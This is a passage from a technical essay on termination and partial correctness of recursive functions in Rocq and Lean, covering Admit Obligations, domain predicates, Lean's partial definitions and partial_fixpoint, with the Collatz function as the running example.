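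The usual accessibility proof for a measure f shows by induction on n that every a with f(a) < n is accessible, and then takes n = f(a) + 1. Evaluating a recursive call removes one successor from n and passes the proof of the decrease along without inspecting it. The proof of the decrease can therefore be opaque, but the proof that the order is well-founded has to be transparent. A comment in Rocq's *Library Stdlib.Arith.Wf_nat* gives the corresponding program, a loop that counts down from f(a) + 1 and would raise an error at zero. The loop runs on hidden fuel, much like the operator that Lean adopted in version 4.27.

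Functions defined with `Program Fixpoint` can compute too, since Rocq makes their obligations transparent by default. According to the manual, their reduction is "a little more involved" but works well with lazy evaluation.

Neither choice affects proofs that use the unfolding equation, and neither affects extraction, which removes all proofs. Rocq normally stops a program from inspecting a proof to compute data, so that extraction can remove the proof safely. It allows recursion on an accessibility proof because it makes an exception for propositions like `Acc`, which have a single constructor that contains only proofs. Inspecting such a proof gives a program no information, because the proof can take only one form.

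The extracted programs compute the same results but differ in readability. Pennings found that `Function` gives OCaml code close to what a programmer would write. His Equations version packs the two arguments into a pair and unpacks it at every step, and `Program Fixpoint` leaves traces of its obligations in the code.

### Admitted obligations

Programmers who cannot prove an obligation can write `Admit Obligations`, which turns every remaining obligation into an axiom. Here it is applied to the Collatz function:

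```
Definition next (n : nat) : nat :=
  if Nat.even n then Nat.div2 n else 3 * n + 1.

Program Fixpoint steps (n : nat) {measure n} : nat :=
  match n with
  | 1 => 0
  | _ => S (steps (next n))
  end.
Admit Obligations.
```

The decrease obligation is the same false statement that `sorry` covered in Lean, next(n) < n for every n other than 1, and Rocq accepts it as an axiom. With `fix_sub_eq`, a user can then prove the unfolding equation, which at 0 reads

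steps 0 = S (steps 0).

`False` follows, as in Lean. The contradiction is easier to overlook here because `Program` does not generate the equation. A file could contain dozens of theorems about `steps` without mentioning its value at 0, but `Print Assumptions` would list the admitted obligation for any theorem that depends on it. The same mistake is possible in Equations, which shares `Program`'s obligation mechanism according to the Equations introduction. Equations would also generate the contradictory equation automatically.

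The extracted program is unaffected, like the compiled one in Lean, but evaluation inside Rocq can get stuck. With an accessibility proof like the one above, `steps 6` starts with 7 units of hidden fuel, which the calls on 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8 and 4 use up. At 2, the kernel has to reduce a proof that 2 < 0, but the only one available rests on the axiom, so evaluation stops there. `steps 8` needs only the calls on 8, 4, 2 and 1, so it evaluates to 3.

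`Admit Obligations` does not work for structurally recursive functions. The guard checker may have to inspect an obligation's proof to verify that the argument gets smaller, but `Admit Obligations` replaces that proof with an axiom, which has no body to inspect.

Charguéraud's *Proof Pearl* describes a safer way to postpone a termination proof, using a fixed-point combinator that accepts any function body. Users obtain the unfolding equation only after they prove that the recursive calls decrease, so an unfinished proof leaves them without the equation but introduces no contradiction.

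### What Rocq users choose

Leroy, who wrote the verified C compiler CompCert, used and taught a mixture of `Fix`, `Function` and `Program Fixpoint` for 20 years before settling on something simpler. He compared the existing methods by how readable the definition is, how easily one can prove things about it, whether it needs axioms, and how natural the extracted code looks. Only `Function` did well on all four, and it is a legacy feature. His alternative is to make the accessibility proof an ordinary argument:

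```
Program Fixpoint log2 (n : nat) (A : Acc lt n)
    {struct A} : nat :=
  match n with
  | 0 => 0
  | 1 => 0
  | S (S p) => S (log2 (S (Nat.div2 p)) (Acc_inv A _))
  end.
```

`log2` is defined by structural recursion on the accessibility proof A. `Program` only helps fill in the underscore, which stands for the proof that the argument decreases. `Acc_inv` derives from A the proof that the smaller number is accessible. Extraction deletes A and leaves the naive recursive function. To prove something about `log2`, Leroy advises well-founded induction on n, followed by a case analysis of A that unfolds the function by one step. Induction on A quickly runs into technical trouble, though it looks more natural.

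Pennings agrees with most of Leroy's grades, although he finds the extra arguments harder to read. He recommends Leroy's method for code meant for extraction and Equations otherwise. He also thinks Leroy's method is better for teaching, because students can see how it works. Geuvers and Pennings (2026) have since turned Leroy's method into a design pattern for both definitions and proofs in *A systematic approach to "Well-founded recursion done right"*. Nobody in this group recommends `Program Fixpoint` with a measure for new work, and I think the missing unfolding equation is enough reason to avoid it.

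A theorem about Leroy's version has to mention A. For example, it may state that 2 to the power `log2 n A` is at most n, for every positive n and every proof A. Since `lt_wf` supplies a suitable A for every n, the theorem covers all positive integers. When the extra argument is a proof that exists only for some inputs, a theorem of this form covers only those inputs.

### Functions that take a termination proof

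The Equations tutorial defines a search that takes a function f from natural numbers to Booleans and tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until f returns true. In general, no measure of the current position gets smaller, so the tutorial defines a relation in which m + 1 counts as smaller than m if f has returned false on every number up to m. This relation is well-founded if f returns true somewhere, so the search takes a proof that it does as an argument. If f returns false everywhere, no such proof exists, and the theorem that the search finds a number on which f returns true does not apply.

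Ana Bove and Venanzio Capretta developed a general method in the early 2000s, which derives the condition from the function's own code. The programmer defines a domain predicate, a proposition that holds of exactly those inputs on which the function terminates. It has one constructor for each case of the function and one premise for each recursive call. For the Collatz function, this gives:

```
Inductive D : nat -> Prop :=
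  | D_one  : D 1
  | D_next : forall n, n <> 1 -> D (next n) -> D n.
```

A proof of `D n` traces the path from n to 1. The proof of `D 27` uses `D_next` 111 times and `D_one` once. The function then recurses on this proof:

```
Fixpoint stepsD (n : nat) (d : D n) {struct d} : nat :=
  match Nat.eq_dec n 1 with
  | left _  => 0
  | right h => S (stepsD (next n) (D_inv n d h))
  end.
```

`D_inv` takes the proof of `D (next n)` out of `d`, the proof of `D n`. The programmer must define it transparently so that the guard checker can confirm that the result is a subterm of `d`. The function tests whether `n = 1` and uses `d` only to justify the recursive call. It cannot match on `d` to choose a branch, because `D` has two constructors and Rocq's exception for `Acc` does not apply. Moving `D` from `Prop` to `Type` would lift this restriction, but extraction would then keep the proof, and the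 running program would need a trace of all 111 steps before it could count them.

Partial correctness of `stepsD` is now provable without assumptions, meaning that for every n and every proof d of `D n`, `stepsD n d` applications of `next` starting from n give 1. For n = 1, `D_one` supplies the proof of `D 1`, and the count is 0. For n = 27, a proof of `D 27` must first be built, which a tactic can do, and the count is 111.

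The theorem is vacuous at n = 0 because `D 0` has no proof. Only `D_next` could prove `D 0`, and its premise would be `D (next 0)`, which is `D 0` again. Any proof of `D 0` would therefore contain a smaller proof of `D 0`, which is impossible because proofs are finite. As a result, Rocq users can prove both that `stepsD 0 d = 5` for every proof d of `D 0` and that `stepsD 0 d = 6` for every such d. The two statements don't contradict each other, since no such d exists.

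A function can have a domain that is empty altogether. The earlier example f(n) = 1 + f(n) has a single case with a single recursive call, so its domain predicate has one constructor, which derives `E n` from `E n`:

```
Inductive E : nat -> Prop :=
  | E_next : forall n, E n -> E n.
```

Rocq accepts this predicate and a function f that recurses on its proofs. The equation `f n (E_next n e) = S (f n e)` holds for every n and e, but it is harmless here because `E n` is never provable. For the same reason, any other statement about f that is made for all proofs of `E n` is true, including the statement that f always returns 42.

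A second theorem is therefore needed to show which inputs are in the domain. For `log2`, it would cover every natural number. For `stepsD`, the claim that `D n` holds for every positive n is the Collatz conjecture. Because the two theorems are separate, a programmer can verify the code without settling the conjecture and without the contradiction that `Admit Obligations` introduced.

Extraction removes d, so the OCaml version of `stepsD` is the ordinary loop. It runs forever on 0, as the extracted division does with a divisor of 0.

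### Nested recursion and the Braga method

Domain predicates are harder to define when a recursive call's argument is the result of another recursive call. A standard example is John McCarthy's 91 function f, which returns n − 10 if n > 100 and f(f(n + 11)) otherwise. For n ≤ 100, its domain predicate should require both n + 11 and f(n + 11) to be in the domain. But this requirement mentions f, which cannot be defined until the domain predicate exists. Some type theories allow the two to be defined together, but Rocq does not.

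Dominique Larchey-Wendling and Jean-François Monin's Braga method avoids the circularity by starting from the graph. As with `Function`, the graph is an inductive relation G between inputs and outputs, but here the programmer writes it before the function exists. For n ≤ 100, G relates n to w if it relates n + 11 to some v and v to w. The domain predicate can then require both n + 11 and every v with G(n + 11, v) to be in the domain.

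The function takes an input x with a proof that x is in the domain, and returns a value y with a proof of G(x, y). Both proofs are in `Prop`, so extraction removes them and leaves the original nested program.

This also lets the programmer prove partial correctness before termination, which the 91 function needs. Induction on the graph shows that any result is 91 for n ≤ 100 and n − 10 for larger n. The termination proof can then use 101 − n as the measure. The inner call's argument is n + 11. The outer call's argument is the result for n + 11, which is 91 if n ≤ 89 and n + 1 if n is between 90 and 100. These arguments are all larger than n, so the measure decreases at both calls and every natural number is in the domain. Lean's well-founded recursion would require the programmer to put this information about the result into the function's return type.

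## Lean's partial definitions

Lean programmers who cannot prove termination, or do not want to, can put the keyword `partial` in front of a definition:

```
partial def steps (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n = 1 then 0 else 1 + steps (next n)
```

Lean requires no termination proof and gives no warning. The compiled program returns 0 for n = 1 and 111 for n = 27, and it runs out of stack space for n = 0. In Lean's logic, however, `steps` is an opaque constant, so users can prove hardly anything about it.

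### What Lean generates

According to Lean's *Significant changes from Lean 3*, `partial` produces an auxiliary definition that holds the real code and an opaque constant that has the function's name and type. Hamelin (2023), in *Unfold partial function*, asked why he could not prove anything about such a function, and another user, Horațiu Cheval, answered by writing out the two parts by hand. For `steps` they are:

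```
unsafe def stepsCode (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n = 1 then 0 else 1 + stepsCode (next n)

@[implemented_by stepsCode]
opaque steps (n : Nat) : Nat
```

The keyword `unsafe` permits unrestricted recursion, but Lean does not allow unsafe functions in theorems. The `implemented_by` attribute makes the compiler run `stepsCode` wherever a program calls `steps`. The last line gives `steps` a type but no value, so Lean supplies one, such as the function that returns 0 for every n. This value does not affect proofs because the kernel never unfolds an opaque constant.

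According to the Lean Language Reference, the kernel type-checks the body as though Lean had recursive definitions, and then discards it. The definition of `steps` would fail this check if one of its branches returned a string.

Hamelin's function returned its argument, except on 2, where it called itself forever. He wanted to prove that it returns 3 when given 3, but the tactics for unfolding a definition failed. Cheval added that Lean's `#reduce` command, which evaluates a term by the rules of the logic, leaves the function's call on 4 unevaluated. Hamelin decided to add a step argument, which is the fuel method.

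The developers chose this design because it was simple and fast. They were writing Lean 4 in Lean itself, and they needed general recursion before the system had tactics or well-founded recursion. They also wanted partial functions to run as efficiently as OCaml functions. They knew that the proof assistant Isabelle lets users prove properties of partial functions, but had no plans at the time to support this in Lean.

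### Why the return type must be inhabited

Lean does demand one proof, namely that the function's type has an element. This rules out loops of type `Empty`. Kitsune-Violet (2025), in *Lean cannot prove `partial def` inhabitable*, received a small example of this kind, here with the function renamed:

```
partial def spin (n : Nat) : Empty := spin (n + 1)
```

Lean rejects it with this message:

```
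failed to compile 'partial' definition 'spin', could not prove that the type
  Nat → Empty
is nonempty.
```

Kitsune-Violet had expected the body of a definition to count as evidence that its type has an element. Aaron Liu replied that this would be circular, because the body calls the function itself (the body of `spin` is only such a call).

`partial` cannot introduce a contradiction that Lean did not already have, because the type of a partial function must be inhabited. Suppose someone derived `False` with the help of `steps`. The kernel uses only the type of `steps`, so we could replace `steps` everywhere with the function that always returns 0, and the derivation would still check as a proof of `False` that uses no partial function. Mario Carneiro made the same point in answer to Gallicchio (2022), in *how to tell if defs rely on partial defs?*, where he said that opaque definitions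 let users prove nothing they could not prove before. Axioms can introduce a contradiction, since a user can declare an axiom of any type, including `False`.

Lean searches automatically for an element of the function's return type, and the search can fail even when an element obviously exists. Goens (2022), in *partial recursive def*, wrote a partial function whose return type, `Bar`, had the constant `bar1` as an element. Lean rejected the function until the declaration of `Bar` included `deriving Inhabited`, which registers an element for the search to find.

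Kitsune-Violet's own function took two parsers, which are programs that read values from text, and returned a parser for a list followed by a value of some other type b. A parser for lists alone is easy to supply, since it can return the empty list without reading anything, and Lean accepted a similar function in the same file for this reason. Kitsune-Violet's case was harder because b might have no values. A programmer could have built the required element from the second argument, a parser for b, but Lean's search did not find it.

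Gallicchio (2023), in *when args argue inhabited*, had the same problem with a loop that took its starting value as an argument, and solved it by declaring an element of the whole function type by hand. nrs (2024), in *Failed to compile partial definition*, instead added an assumption to the function that its return type has an element, which every caller must then prove.

The error can also appear without an explicit `partial` because, according to The Lean Language Reference, the keyword `meta`, which marks code that runs while Lean processes a file, implies `partial` if the definition has no termination measure.

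### Statements about a partial function

The consistency argument also shows that Lean cannot prove certain statements about `steps`. If Lean proves a statement about `steps`, the same proof works for any other function from natural numbers to natural numbers. So if Lean is consistent, it cannot prove a statement that fails for one such function. For example, Lean cannot prove `steps 1 = 0`, although the code returns 0 immediately when n is 1, because the statement fails for the function that always returns 5. Lean cannot prove `steps 1 ≠ 0` either, because that fails for the function that always returns 0.

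| Statement | Provable? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| `steps 1 = 0` | No | `steps 1` returns 0 |
| `steps 27 = 111` | No | `steps 27` returns 111 |
| `steps 27 ≠ 5` | No | `steps 27` returns 111 |
| The unfolding equation for all positive n | No | It follows the equation at every call |
| `steps n = steps n` | Yes | It may or may not return |
| `steps 0 < steps 0 + 1` | Yes | `steps 0` never returns |
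| `∃ r, steps 0 = r` | Yes | `steps 0` never returns |

Lean users can prove that the unfolding equation for `steps`, as written in its source code, is false at n = 0.

The last statement in the table, "there is an r with steps 0 = r", looks like a claim that the call returns. Its proof takes one line:

```
theorem steps_zero : ∃ r, steps 0 = r := ⟨steps 0, rfl⟩
```

The proof takes `steps 0` as r. This leaves only `steps 0 = steps 0` to prove, which holds whatever the code of `steps` is. A statement of this form is true of every total function, so proving it does not show whether the program terminates.

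A real termination claim has to describe the computation, for example by stating that some number of applications of `next` takes n to 1. This is provable for n = 27, with 111 applications, and false for n = 0. But it is a claim about `next`, and Lean provides no theorem connecting it to the partial `steps`.

One way around these limits is the tactic `native_decide`, which proves a statement by compiling a test for it, running the test and trusting the answer. In the discussion *underdefined computable definitions*, von Raumer (2025) asked for a definition that has a value when it runs but that nobody can prove anything about. Kyle Miller suggested a division function whose result for a zero divisor is an opaque constant that depends on the dividend. With the `div` that returns 0 for a zero divisor, `rfl` proves that 2 and 3 give the same result when divided by zero, but with Miller's version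 it does not. François Dorais warned that `native_decide` still proves it, because compiled code can evaluate the opaque definition.

A user could prove `steps 27 = 111` in the same way, but the proof would depend on an axiom that the compiler is correct. For a statement about `steps 0`, the tactic would recurse forever, as the program does.

### An error that no theorem exposes

Theorems about functions that call a partial function can be more useful. The Lean manual gives an example with prime numbers, shown here with some variables renamed:

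```
def isPrime (n : Nat) : Bool := Id.run do
  for d in [2:n] do
    if d * d > n then return true
    if n % d = 0 then return false
  return true

partial def nextPrime (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  let m := n + 1
  if isPrime m then m else nextPrime m
```

`isPrime` tries each divisor d from 2 up to n − 1 and stops early once d² exceeds n. `nextPrime` tests n + 1, n + 2 and so on until it finds a prime. `nextPrime` always terminates because there are infinitely many primes, but the manual marks it `partial` because the termination proof would take some work.

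The manual then defines `answerUser` and `answerOtherUser`, which both return "The next prime is" followed by `nextPrime n`. One inserts the number into a string, and the other joins a list of words with spaces. Lean proves by `rfl` that the two functions are equal, because the strings are the same even when `nextPrime n` is treated as an unknown number. A programmer can use the theorem to justify replacing one function with the other, and it would hold for any function in place of `nextPrime`.

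That includes functions that don't always return primes, such as `nextPrime`. For n = 1, the loop in `isPrime` covers the numbers from 2 up to 0, so its body never runs and the last line returns true. `nextPrime 0` starts by testing 1, so it returns 1, which is not a prime. Both answer functions then report 1 as the next prime, and the theorem that they agree is still true.

`isPrime` is an ordinary function, so a user can find the mistake in it by proving `isPrime 1 = true`. But no theorem about `nextPrime` can expose the mistake unless the proof trusts compiled code. Without that trust, neither `nextPrime 0 = 1` nor `nextPrime 0 = 2` is provable. Someone who tries to prove that `nextPrime` always returns a prime will get stuck at the opaque constant, just as they would if the code were correct. Running `nextPrime 0` reveals the error immediately.

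### Return types that carry a specification

The type `Nat → Nat` promises very little, so theorems that depend only on this type are weak. Lean also has much more informative types. For example, an element of `{m : Nat // m > n}` is a natural number m together with a proof that m is greater than n. A partial function can have this return type if the programmer first supplies an element:

```
instance (n : Nat) : Nonempty {m : Nat // m > n} :=
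  ⟨⟨n + 1, by omega⟩⟩

partial def above (n : Nat) : {m : Nat // m > n} :=
  above n

theorem above_gt (n : Nat) : (above n).val > n :=
  (above n).property
```

The first definition shows that the type has an element, n + 1. The function `above` calls itself on the same argument, so it never returns. Yet `above_gt` proves that the result of `above` is greater than n for every n. The proof is the second component of that result.

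The same construction works for much stronger specifications. Suppose the return type consists of the sorted rearrangements of the input list. A library sorting function supplies an element of this type, so Lean accepts a partial function that only calls itself, and users can prove that it sorts every list. They can even prove that it returns [1, 2, 3] on [3, 1, 2], because a list of numbers has only one sorted rearrangement. A benchmark that gave a model such a return type and accepted any body that compiles would accept this function, even though it loops forever.

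Theorems of this kind still establish partial correctness if the compiled program follows the source code. If a call returns after recursing at most k levels deep, replacing every deeper call with the element the programmer supplied doesn't change the result, because the program never reaches those calls. The computation then consists of finitely many copies of the function's body. The kernel has checked that each copy produces a result of the promised type if the calls inside it do, so the returned value meets the specification.

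A more precise return type would have exposed the error in `nextPrime`. If the function had to return a prime greater than n, Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes would provide the required element. The programmer would also have to prove that m is prime whenever `isPrime m` is true. No such proof exists for m = 1, so Lean would reject the definition. Lean would still accept a version that looped on every input.

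The natural specification for `steps` is that its result k satisfies nextᵏ(n) = 1. No k satisfies this at n = 0, so the return type is empty there and Lean rejects the partial definition. Excluding 0 would not help, because supplying an element of the return type for every positive n would prove the Collatz conjecture. The programmer could assume that k exists, as nrs did for the return type. The theorem would then apply to 27 only after someone had proved the assumption for 27, and it would be vacuous at 0, like the theorem about `stepsD` in Rocq.

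### Why callers need no mark

A function that calls a partial function does not have to be marked `partial` itself. An introduction to Lean gives the example of `process`, which goes through a list and calls the partial function `dump`. According to the introduction, `process` does not need the mark because its list gets shorter at every recursive call. This puzzled Reddy (2024), who objected in *Usage of partial functions in total function* that `process` cannot terminate if `dump` does not.

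This is correct for the running program, but `partial` concerns only how Lean justifies a function's own recursion to the kernel. In the logic, `dump` is a constant and every call to it has a value, so the structural recursion in `process` is fine. Henrik Böving replied that callers cannot derive a contradiction from `dump`, since nobody can unfold it and its return type is inhabited. Functions marked `unsafe` have neither safeguard, so any function that calls one must also be unsafe.

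A caller's termination proof therefore says nothing about the functions that it calls. Here is an extreme case:

```
def atMostZero (n : Nat) : Nat := min (steps n) 0
```

This definition is not recursive and is not marked `partial`. Lean users can prove that `atMostZero n = 0` for every n, because the smaller of any natural number and 0 is 0. But the compiled program computes `steps n` before it takes the minimum, so `atMostZero 0` never returns.

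A definition may also rely on a partial function hidden in the library. Gallicchio's 2022 thread began with a function that increased a counter inside `while true`. He could declare it with a plain `def` because the library implemented such loops with a partial function. He asked how to tell whether a definition relies on a partial one. Carneiro answered that partial definitions are "intentionally not viral", and that a list of dependencies would not show whether a program terminates, since a function marked `partial` may always return. `nextPrime` is an example. The `#print` command shows whether a single function is opaque.

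### Allowing the equation for harmless functions

If a partial function always terminates, its unfolding equation would do no harm. Bradley (2025), in *Why can't we reason about general recursion?*, asked whether a future version of Lean could allow it, and gave this example:

```
partial def silly (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n else silly (n + 1)
```

The function rounds n up to an even number and makes at most one recursive call. Miller replied that Lean would have to distinguish it from a function such as this one:

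```
partial def bad (b : Bool) : Bool := !(bad b)
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the equation for `bad` equates `bad true` with its own negation. Miller added the equation as an axiom and derived `False` in a few lines. Lean's check for an inhabited type cannot detect this contradiction.

He advised against marking a function `partial` if you can prove that it terminates. For `silly`, the measure n % 2 is enough to prove termination, since it drops from 1 to 0 at the recursive call. This advice does not help users of a library whose author chose `partial` for convenience. Bradley thought that a string-splitting function in Lean's library had once been such a case, and asked whether a user could add a termination proof afterwards. Miller answered that Lean cannot turn an opaque constant into a definition.

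I think Miller's objection rules out an automatic equation, but not one that users obtain by supplying a proof. Reichert proposed a fixpoint operator of this kind in *Extrinsic finiteness proofs for iterators* (October 2025), and a version of it became `extrinsicFix`. In the logic, Reichert's operator defines the function as the usual well-founded fixpoint if the recursion is well-founded, and as an opaque partial function otherwise. The compiled program is the same loop in both cases. The return type must still be inhabited, which Reichert considered unavoidable.

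Lean's *Init.WFExtrinsicFix* also includes `partialExtrinsicFix`, whose unfolding equation holds at each input that is accessible under a relation the programmer chooses. At other inputs, the function behaves as if it were marked `partial`. For the Collatz function, the relation would place next(n) below n whenever n ≠ 1. Nothing is below 1, so 1 is accessible and its count is provably 0. A user can show that 27 is accessible by following its 111 steps, and can then prove that its count is 111. The function stays opaque at 0, which is not accessible because it is below itself.

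Lean could add a recursive function's equation without risk of contradiction if some function satisfies it, even if the recursion never terminates. For example, Gallicchio's loop calls itself on x + 1 forever, so its equation is loop(x) = loop(x + 1), which every constant function satisfies. In the thread with Bradley, Miller pointed to a new feature by Breitner that accepts certain partial functions because their equations have solutions.

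## Lean's partial fixpoints

Lean 4.17.0 introduced the keyword `partial_fixpoint`, the feature Miller pointed to, in March 2025 (Breitner, *F91 in Lean*, 2025). A programmer writes it after a recursive definition in place of a termination proof. Lean then tries to prove that some total function satisfies the definition, read as an equation. If the proof succeeds, Lean uses such a function in the logic and provides the unfolding equation as a theorem. The compiler still works from the source text.

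According to the Lean Language Reference, this works for two classes of functions. Functions in the first class have an inhabited return type and make all their recursive calls in tail position, meaning that they return the result of the call unchanged. Functions in the second class return their result in a suitable monad, a type with an operation for running one computation after another. The usual example is `Option`, where an element of `Option Nat` is either `none` or `some k` for a number k.

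### A search that may never end

The manual's first example, with a variable renamed, looks for the smallest number, from `start` upwards, that passes a test p:

```
def find (p : Nat → Bool) (start : Nat := 0) : Nat :=
  if p start then start else find p (start + 1)
partial_fixpoint
```

The `:= 0` makes the search start from 0 if the caller gives no starting point. Suppose that 7 is the first number to pass the test. Eight uses of the unfolding equation then prove that `find p` is 7. If no number passes, the equation yields only

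find p 0 = find p 1 = find p 2 = …

Every constant function satisfies this. According to the manual, `find` could return 42 in that case, or any other number.

In *Using `partial_fixpoint`*, Dorais (2025) asked how to prove that the result of `find p i` passes the test `p` whenever some number j ≥ i does. He had written the proof as a recursive theorem that, like `find`, ended with `partial_fixpoint`. Kyle Miller explained that this fails because the return type has to be inhabited. A theorem's return type is the proposition itself, so the proposition would already need a proof before Lean could accept the recursive one.

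Miller then proved the theorem by induction on the distance k from i to j. If k is 0, then i passes the test, and one unfolding shows that `find` returns i. If the distance is k + 1, one unfolding shows that `find` either returns i, which passes, or continues from i + 1, which is k away from j. The proof uses nothing about `find` except its equation. The search function in the Equations tutorial took a proof that j exists as an argument, while here only the theorem assumes it.

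Dorais went on to define a function that is much more powerful in the logic than any program can be:

```
def test (p : Nat → Bool) : Bool := p (find p)
```

He proved that `test p` is true exactly when some number satisfies p. If one does, Miller's theorem shows that `find p` satisfies p. If none does, `find p` is still some number in the logic, but it doesn't satisfy p. So in the logic, `test` decides whether an unbounded search succeeds, which would be enough to solve the halting problem. The compiled `test` either returns true or runs forever, so proving `test p = false` proves that the program loops on p.

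James Gallicchio replied that this was no worse than using classical logic, where every proposition is true or false whether or not a program can find out which. He added that compiled Lean code is only supposed to be partially correct with respect to the logic. Dorais still saw a danger in code like this, adapted to the order of arguments above:

```
def min (f : Nat → Nat) : Nat :=
  f (find fun i => !test fun j => f j < f i)
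```

`min` looks for the first i such that no j has f(j) < f(i), and returns f(i). The theorems that `min f` is the minimum of f and that `min (fun _ => 0) = 0` are easy to prove, but the program never returns for any f. When the outer search reaches the first i at which f is smallest, `test` searches forever for a j with a smaller value. The definition of `min` contains no recursion and no keyword indicating that it may not terminate, because the recursion is inside `find`.

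### Why a solution exists

Lean proves that an equation has a solution by building one from approximations. The Collatz function with return type `Option Nat` shows how:

```
def stepsO (n : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if n = 1 then some 0 else (· + 1) <$> stepsO (next n)
partial_fixpoint
```

The operator `<$>` applies a function to the number inside `some` and leaves `none` unchanged. Let F(g) be the function body with the recursive call replaced by an arbitrary function g. F(g) returns `some 0` at 1, and at any other n it returns g(next(n)) with 1 added.

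The approximations need an order. In `Option Nat`, `none` is below everything and no two different numbers are comparable. For functions, f ⊑ g means that f(n) is below or equal to g(n) for every n, so g gives the same answer as f wherever f gives a number, and may give more. The lowest function, ⊥, returns `none` everywhere. Applying F to it repeatedly gives:

| Approximation | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 27 |
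|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | none | none | none | none | none |
| F(⊥) | none | some 0 | none | none | none |
| F²(⊥) | none | some 0 | some 1 | none | none |
| F³(⊥) | none | some 0 | some 1 | some 2 | none |
| F¹¹²(⊥) | none | some 0 | some 1 | some 2 | some 111 |

A number stays in the table once it has appeared, so the approximations form a chain, a set in which any two elements are comparable. Lean defines the function as the least upper bound of this chain. For a given input, the function returns `some k` if `k` appears in some row for that input, and `none` otherwise. For 27, a number first appears in row 112, and for 0, none ever appears. A result of `some k` therefore means that the recursion ends after finitely many calls.

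The general theorem behind this is a variant of the Knaster–Tarski theorem. A partial order is chain-complete if every chain has a least upper bound, and F is monotone if f ⊑ g implies F(f) ⊑ F(g). Every monotone function F on a chain-complete partial order has a least fixpoint, the least f with f = F(f). For some monotone functions, the least upper bound of the approximations reached in finitely many steps is not yet a fixpoint, so Lean's library continues the iteration transfinitely.

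A return type such as `Nat` has no `none` to serve as the lowest element, so Lean picks some element w of the type for that role and treats all others as incomparable with one another. A tail call is monotone in this order because it returns the recursive call's result unchanged, but adding 1 to that result is not monotone. The original `steps` does this in its body. If w = 0 and the result of the recursive call moves up from 0 to 7, the body's result changes from 1 to 8, and 1 is not below 8 in this order. Lean therefore rejects `steps` with return type `Nat`, and it must reject it because the equation at 0 has no solution.

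`partial_fixpoint` also rejects some functions that always terminate. The manual gives an example that finds the position of an element in a list and returns −1 if the element is absent. The function adds 1 to the result of the recursive call unless that result is −1, so the call is not in tail position. Lean reports that it could not prove the function monotone, although structural recursion would handle it.

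Lean proves monotonicity with a tactic that follows the syntax of the function's body. The tactic splits `if` and `match` expressions into their branches, discards parts that contain no recursive call, and applies known rules for library functions. One rule covers `List.mapM`, which runs a monadic function on every element of a list, so a function that reverses a tree can pass itself to `mapM` to reverse the subtrees. Rocq's `Function` does not allow a function to pass itself to another function.

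For functions into `Option`, the main restriction is that the body cannot match on the result of its own recursive call. Without it, a programmer could write a function that returns `some 0` if its own call on the same input returns `none`, and `none` otherwise. No function satisfies that equation. The tactic checks the restriction syntactically, so it also rejects a match that turns `none` into `none` and `some r` into `some (r + 1)`, although it accepts the equivalent code with `<$>`.

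### The Collatz function with an accumulator

Programmers can make the Collatz function tail-recursive by carrying the count along in a second argument:

```
def stepsAcc (n acc : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n = 1 then acc else stepsAcc (next n) (acc + 1)
partial_fixpoint
```

Lean accepts this with the plain return type `Nat`. One unfolding proves `stepsAcc 1 0 = 0`, and 112 unfoldings prove `stepsAcc 27 0 = 111`. The equality is propositional, so `rfl` does not prove either statement. At n = 0 the equation is

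stepsAcc 0 acc = stepsAcc 0 (acc + 1).

The equation for `steps` was impossible to satisfy but is now harmless. It implies only that the result at 0 does not depend on the accumulator, and the program runs forever on that input.

But the value at 0 can still interfere with a proof. Anyone verifying a function with an accumulator would expect to prove that

stepsAcc n acc = acc + stepsAcc n 0,

and for every n that reaches 1 this is true. At n = 0 it is false, because the left side is the same for every accumulator and the right side is not. The lemma needs the hypothesis that n reaches 1. So does the theorem that `stepsAcc n 0` applications of `next` take n to 1, since no number of applications takes 0 to 1. With the hypothesis, Miller's induction proves both. Assuming n > 0 instead would be simpler to state, but a proof of the theorem in that form would prove the Collatz conjecture.

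### The partial correctness theorem

For functions into `Option`, Lean generates a further theorem that makes such hypotheses unnecessary. The manual illustrates it with a function that searches a list, shown here with its arguments reordered:

```
def findIndex (p : α → Bool) (xs : List α) : Option Nat :=
  match xs with
  | []      => none
  | y :: ys =>
    if p y then some 0
    else (· + 1) <$> findIndex p ys
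partial_fixpoint
```

The generated theorem, slightly rearranged, is:

```
theorem findIndex.partial_correctness
    (p : α → Bool) (motive : List α → Nat → Prop)
    (h : ∀ (g : List α → Option Nat),
      (∀ xs r, g xs = some r → motive xs r) →
      ∀ xs r,
        (match xs with
         | []      => none
         | y :: ys => if p y then some 0
                      else (· + 1) <$> g ys) = some r →
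        motive xs r) :
    ∀ xs r, findIndex p xs = some r → motive xs r
```

The `motive` is the property to prove, a relation between an input and a number returned for it. To prove the hypothesis `h`, the user replaces the recursive call with an arbitrary function `g`, assumes that every number `g` returns has the property, and shows that every number the body returns has it too. It follows that every number `findIndex` returns has the property.

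The manual uses the theorem to prove that the element at the returned position passes the test. The motive is that xs has an element at position r and p is true of it. The proof has three cases:

- For the empty list, the body returns `none`, so there is no number to check.
- If p is true of the first element y, the body returns 0, and y is at position 0.
- Otherwise the body returns r' + 1, where r' is the number that g returned for the tail ys. By assumption the element at position r' of ys passes the test, and the same element is at position r' + 1 of the whole list.

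This proof does not use the fact that the list gets shorter. The theorem does not show that `findIndex` returns the first suitable position; proving that would take a stronger motive.

The argument from the first section, with the motive "r applications of `next` take n to 1", proves partial correctness for `stepsO`. The theorem holds for every natural number n.

A motive can also ignore the result. Take "n is not 0". If the body returns a number because n = 1, then n is not 0. If it returns a number because g returned one for next(n), then by assumption next(n) is not 0, and since next(0) = 0, n is not 0 either. So `stepsO n = some r` implies n ≠ 0, for every r. At n = 0 this rules out every `some r`, and the only value left is `none`:

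```
stepsO 0 = none
```

This is a theorem of Lean's logic that records that a program does not terminate. For `stepsO`, the unfolding equation alone is enough to prove it, since a result of `some k` at 0 would have to equal `some (k + 1)`. The equation is not enough for an accumulator version with return type `Option Nat`, because returning `some 5` at 0 for every accumulator value would satisfy it. The partial correctness theorem, used with the same motive, excludes that solution.

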